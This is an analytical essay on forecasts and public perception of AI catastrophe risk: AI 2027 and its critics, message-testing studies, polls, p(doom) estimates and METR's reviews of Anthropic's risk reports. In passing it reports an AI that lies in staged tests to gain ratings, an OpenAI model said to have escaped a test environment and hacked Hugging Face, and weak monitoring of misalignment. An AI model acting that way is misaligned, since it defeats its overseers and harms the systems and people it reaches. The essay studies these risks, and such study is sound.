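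These are serious objections to the size of the estimate, and the first also applies to the step from one milestone to the other. Progress may still have accelerated, and Tadepalli did not deny that. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, took a position in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below half and worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

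The hedges began to disappear again almost at once. Tadepalli quoted the 35 to 65 percent correctly but then summarized the authors' view as "they predict superintelligence in 2027". This overstates their forecast, which was a chance of about one in two if nobody slows down. The full title of their post made the slip easy, because it includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" without the probability or the condition.

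The sequence of forecasts is awkward for everyone who took a firm position in 2025. titotal's criticisms of the model were largely right, and correcting its errors moved the date later, but the original, earlier date now looks more plausible than the corrected one did. This does not vindicate the original model, because a forecast can turn out well for reasons unrelated to the calculation behind it. It does show that errors in a model are stronger evidence about the model's quality than about what will happen.

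### Capability and catastrophe

Almost everything that the authors put a number on when they graded the scenario concerns capability: test results, revenue, computing power and the speed of research. AI 2027 became famous for its "race" ending, and none of these scores tests that. A rough way to separate the two is:

chance of catastrophe = chance that AI becomes capable enough × chance that it then has dangerous goals × chance that it then succeeds in taking over

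Suppose someone puts the first factor at 30 percent and the other two together at 20 percent, for a combined probability of 6 percent. If evidence from 2026 persuades them to double the first factor, the combined probability rises to 12 percent, so good capability forecasts matter to the warning. But someone who thinks the other two factors are close to zero has no reason to become worried, however fast AI improves. Nor did the concern of people who rate those factors high depend on a graph of time horizons. The factors may also affect each other, since researchers would have less time to make AI safe if it arrived sooner.

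World3 had a similar gap between the growth people could check and the collapse they could not. AI forecasts are somewhat easier to check, because people can examine the goals and behaviour of existing AIs before any catastrophe. In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI in late 2025 flatters its makers and lies in a few staged tests to get better ratings. AI 2027 also predicted that the extreme outbursts of earlier chatbots would no longer occur unprompted, and the forecasters' own grading lists a possible counterexample, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Such observations are only weak evidence about the second factor, because an AI that flatters people is very different from one that would try to overthrow them.

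The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. If nobody does and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the authors will have been wrong about what they considered likely. Nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right if companies or governments do slow down, as the authors urge.

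## Surveys and message tests: who warns about AI, with what numbers, and who believes them

Most people learn about AI risk from headlines, not from forecasts like AI 2027. Critics have long complained that headlines about human extinction distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and faked pornography. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

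### Do extinction headlines distract?

They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, but ChatGPT rewrote them all in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

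The extinction headlines had an effect. In the first and third experiments, people who read them rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the critics were right, the same people should also have become less worried about present harms. Compared with the control group, their ratings of those harms changed as follows:

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
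|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| How likely they are (1–10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How much they would matter (1–10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and at the usual 5 percent cutoff, three or four would look true by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 points is in the direction the critics feared, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. People in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

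This is good evidence that extinction headlines do not make individual readers much less worried about present harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because people can rate every danger as more worrying at once, but a research funder who spends more on one danger has less for another. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

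*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, argues that the critics would have to show both that talk of extinction causes some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that this effect draws effort away from present harms. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the boom in AI investment, and it also made people worry more about where AI was heading.

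### Jobs, children and a real incident

Even if a warning doesn't distract people, it may not persuade them to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about extinction did worst. The paper's summary ranks extinction last in every demographic group, but in the results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

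This method forces people to choose between messages, so it ranks them without measuring how many people each one persuades or moves to act. A message that comes last may still persuade many people. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the issue to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and they blame the poor result on human psychology. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things that resemble their own experience. They did not test these explanations, but they considered a counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which frightened Americans about nuclear war. They argue that the film worked because its audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right,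 a real incident should make warnings about AI more persuasive too.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that AI developers use. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from July and August in which people turned a dial to show how they felt about each passage of a script. The July script argued that catastrophe was plausible because Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script described the Hugging Face hack instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and they no longer dismissed the future risks as fearmongering.

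This is the most direct comparison so far between citing a speaker and citing an event, but it is rough. Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it changed other passages between the rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about a catastrophe, a result that may matter more for policy.

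Longer texts can also change people's views, at least for an hour. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 people before and after they read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society less favorably and had less confidence in safety testing. Results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, a concern central to most extinction warnings. The questions on safety testing and loss of control differed before and after the reading, which may explain some of the change. In the main experiment, with 718 other people, describing AI in humanlike terms in neutral articles made little difference.

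Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people who came to hear Nate Soares at Harvard. Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, rose from 50.5 percent before the event to 56.9 percent about an hour later. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

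The audience was far from typical, Soares helped write the study, and some people may have given the answers they thought the speaker wanted. The pattern among newcomers is still plausible, since they had the most to learn. But it would also appear if newcomers were less able to spot a weak argument.

None of these researchers questioned people again weeks later, so their results don't show whether any effect on belief lasts. They also didn't compare a stated probability of extinction with the same warning in words, so we can still only guess from experiments on unemployment and COVID-19 how the public takes a figure like 10 percent.

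### What Americans tell pollsters

In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the economist Max Roser compares five polls based on random samples of American adults. He left out online polls that anyone can sign up for, with good reason. One of those found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, only 3 percent agreed.

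*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) is the poll most relevant to extinction. The table also includes a poll by the research centre AP-NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026).

| Pollster and date (2026) | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in between |
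| Quinnipiac University Poll, released 30 September | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, same poll | How much do you trust the leaders of AI companies? | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% not at all |
| AP-NORC, reported 8 October | How fast is AI developing? | 64% "too fast" |
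| Ipsos, 9–13 October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

Roser concludes from the second row that 73 percent of Americans believe AI might threaten humanity's survival. That is fair only if "might" covers very small probabilities, since the question was worded "could potentially" and someone who thinks the probability is 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned. In the same poll, 52 percent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent about AI doing so by itself.

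Polls that mention probabilities have their own problems. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that two-thirds of American adults think it is likely (a chance of at least 61 percent) that advanced AI will cause "significant harm to humanity" if companies develop it without proper safeguards. But significant harm could be much less than extinction, and few people would call something safe without proper safeguards.

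The gap between the parties also depends on the question. Pew found 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited about AI. When YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked in September how serious the risks of AI were, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans chose "very serious". Even this 24-point gap is less than half the gap on climate change.

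Public concern about AI has lasted. When Pew first asked about it in 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited people by about two to one, and the ratio is now more than five to one. But we can't tell from a poll whether warnings of extinction caused the change. Over the same five years, people also encountered chatbots, heard about job losses and fought data centres in their own towns.

Politicians also can't infer much about votes from public concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, found the same share in favour of a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing with a pollster. When researchers asked people in five countries in June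 2025 to rank the world's problems, they put AI below war, climate change and unemployment, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. A legislator may lose no votes by ignoring a view that most voters hold weakly.

### The numbers in use

Experts differ far more than the public debate suggests. Kestin and Soares took their question from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered this version. The median probability was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The gap implies a long tail of high estimates. The lower half of the answers averaged between 0 and 5 percent, so the upper half must have averaged between 27 and 32 percent. Readers need both the median and the mean to see that a large group of researchers was very worried while the majority was much less so.

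Individual estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost 0 to 99 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may not be able to control. The least worried experts also knew the least about basic AI safety concepts. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about it. One respondent thought the most pressing danger was unethical companies, not evil AI.

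Some of the best-known recent statements came after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that day that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) includes the full reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the probability that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Two days after the resignation, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon.

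These numbers look comparable but answer different questions:

| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Not stated | None |
| Audience at Harvard before the talk, March 2026 | 40–60% (median answer) | The same | Not stated | Companies proceed largely unimpeded |
| Geoffrey Hinton, as *Fortune* reports it | 10–20% | Catastrophe | Not stated | None |
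| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "Meaningful" | Irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | None |

Two days later, the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, mixed up two of the statements by attributing Hubinger's number to Coxon and attaching Coxon's date to it. The article itself attributes both correctly. The error matters because, if a 10 percent risk were spread evenly over the ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Maxwell introduced Hubinger's estimate as applying "without proper safeguards", a condition that does not appear in Hubinger's post.

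### Are such numbers any use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability of extinction by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers count similar past events, but there are none to count for extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physical laws, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they argue deserves trust only if the person has a good record on similar questions.

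Such a record is hard to build for rare events. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 unrelated disasters a 1 percent chance. If the forecasts are right, about three will happen, and there is a 5 percent chance that none will. If none did, that would be only just enough evidence to suggest that the forecaster exaggerates, and forecasts of human extinction can never be checked against a series of outcomes. Skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to such events. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 3 percent chance, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, gave it 0.38 percent. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion.

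Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government needs reasons its citizens could accept before it restricts what they do, and that another person's hunch is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

Defenders of p(doom) reply that refusing to state a number does not avoid the judgement but only hides it. As with salting an icy road, a safety measure is worth its cost whenever

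probability of catastrophe > cost of the measure / (share of the risk it removes × loss from the catastrophe)

A rule that costs $20 billion and removes a tenth of the risk is worth having if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.2 percent, assuming the government values preventing the catastrophe at $100 trillion, about a year of world output. An official who accepts these figures and still rejects the rule is acting as though the probability were lower. Critics who dismiss the danger also imply a low probability. Price quotes a *Washington Post* article that called it "a purely hypothetical risk", which sounds neutral but implies that the probability is very low.

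The reply is right about hidden judgements, but it does not make the numbers more reliable. The official may also have doubted that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, so the rejection alone is not enough to infer the official's p(doom).

By this formula, the unreliability of the estimates matters more for expensive policies than for cheap ones. Almost every estimate above, including the superforecasters', exceeds the cheap rule's threshold of 0.2 percent, so the rule is worth having whether the risk is 3 or 30 percent. A ban that cost $10 trillion and halved the risk would be worth having only if the risk were above 20 percent, and the experts' estimates fall on both sides of that figure. Someone who values humanity's whole future at far more than a year's output would get much lower thresholds, but people differ on that valuation too. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore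 strong against using p(doom) to justify drastic measures but weak against using it to justify cheap ones, which they might well support anyway.

### Marketing or confession

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's highest award for their work on AI. The statement contains no probability, date or remedy, which is probably why so many people could sign it. Someone who put the risk at 1 percent and someone who put it at 90 percent could both agree, so the list of names is weak evidence of how worried the signatories were. Two months later, 70 percent of American voters in a YouGov poll agreed with the same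 sentence.

Company heads rarely say that their products might kill everyone. Critics see AI companies' warnings as marketing, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful, and investors like powerful products. The warnings may also lead to rules that only big companies can afford to follow. Hoes and Gilardi list the companies' interests among the common objections to the extinction story, and Gary Marcus raised a similar objection to AI 2027.

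Others treat the warnings as statements against interest. Courts give such statements extra weight because people seldom say things that harm themselves unless they believe what they are saying. A warning can bring regulation, frighten customers and anger the public. Newport described Hubinger's post as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, a response that a company would be unlikely to want from its marketing.

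Neither reading fits every warning. The test is whether the speaker would have said the same thing without believing it. A chief executive who says that AI will be dangerous some day, and that a responsible company should therefore build it first, benefits whether or not the claim is sincere, so the statement is weak evidence of belief. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control and is not clearly on track to have one, which is much harder to explain as advertising.

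Coxon's case is stronger still. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he no longer gained from "juicing up" the company's value, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it is not evidence that he was right, because sincere people are often wrong and he had worked on training models, not on safety.

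His claims were also narrower than many readers assumed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared it would. He also said that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. Hubinger and another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, publicly backed his account.

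Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a very similar post in 2024 by Jan Leike, who had led safety work at OpenAI, and about 1 million for one in February 2026 by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic. Lichtenberg thinks the audience had changed, though the argument hardly had, because by September most Americans opposed having a data centre nearby. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. This can happen to true claims as easily as to false ones, so Coxon's reach does not make him more credible than Leike.

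Lichtenberg is less careful when he counts the views as 100 million accounts telling the world something. One person can view a post many times, and some viewers thought it was nonsense. In Quinnipiac University polls, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March, and 53 percent did at the end of September, three weeks after the post. The post had no visible effect on those answers, but the question was about daily life, not extinction, so the post may have changed other opinions.

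A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained instead that such posts leave the public anxious and unsure what to do. *The Limits to Growth* did offer a remedy, but many readers disliked it. Neither the 2023 statement nor a resignation contains a request to ordinary people, so they can easily agree with it and then forget it.

### The evidence that companies hold

Outsiders can argue about superintelligence from published work, but AI companies have most of the evidence about their newest models, including what the models did in training, how well the monitoring works and what went wrong internally. Anthropic publishes long reports that assess the risk from its own models. METR, the testing organisation whose time horizons AI 2027 used, has reviewed several of these reports.

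These reviews depend on Anthropic's cooperation. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared its draft with and without the passages it cut from the public version. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

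METR went further in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

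A company may have good reasons to withhold such examples, since they could help somebody evade its monitoring. But withholding them made the public version look more reassuring than the full one. This complicates the charge that AI companies exaggerate danger to sell their products. A company can gain from saying that future AI will be dangerously powerful, and also from saying that its current model is safe. So people who discount the first claim because of the company's interests should discount the second for the same reason.

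METR's judgement deserves more weight than Anthropic's on this point, because METR does not sell the model. But METR is not completely independent, since it sees only what the company chooses to show, and a reviewer who was too harsh might not get the next draft. Everyone else has to trust METR's account of the withheld examples. World3's critics could at least run the model themselves once the team had published the equations.

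### Asking everyone at once

Governments tried to address the problem of who delivers the warnings by commissioning a joint assessment after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio chairs the resulting *International AI Safety Report*. Ninety-six experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report summarises research but recommends no policies, so readers have less reason to suspect that its contributors shaped the evidence to support a particular policy.

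It does not estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. The first edition reported that some experts thought people losing control of AI was implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. That description is honest and agrees with the surveys, but it is less useful to an official than a climate assessment because it does not include how many experts hold each view or which view has the better evidence.

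A panel on AI could adopt the IPCC's probability terms, but it has no measurements or tested models of extinction, so its estimates would be no better supported than the individual guesses. The panel can be firmer about measurable things, such as how well current models write software or find security flaws. Bengio signed the 2023 statement, so people who distrust it may also distrust a report he leads, even though the writing team includes experts who disagree with him.

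*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Each of the 272 experts picked the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them. Concentration of power followed with 23.5 percent, and dangerous capabilities with 21.6 percent. The question covered only the years to 2030, so an expert who expects a catastrophe in 2040 could have left it out.
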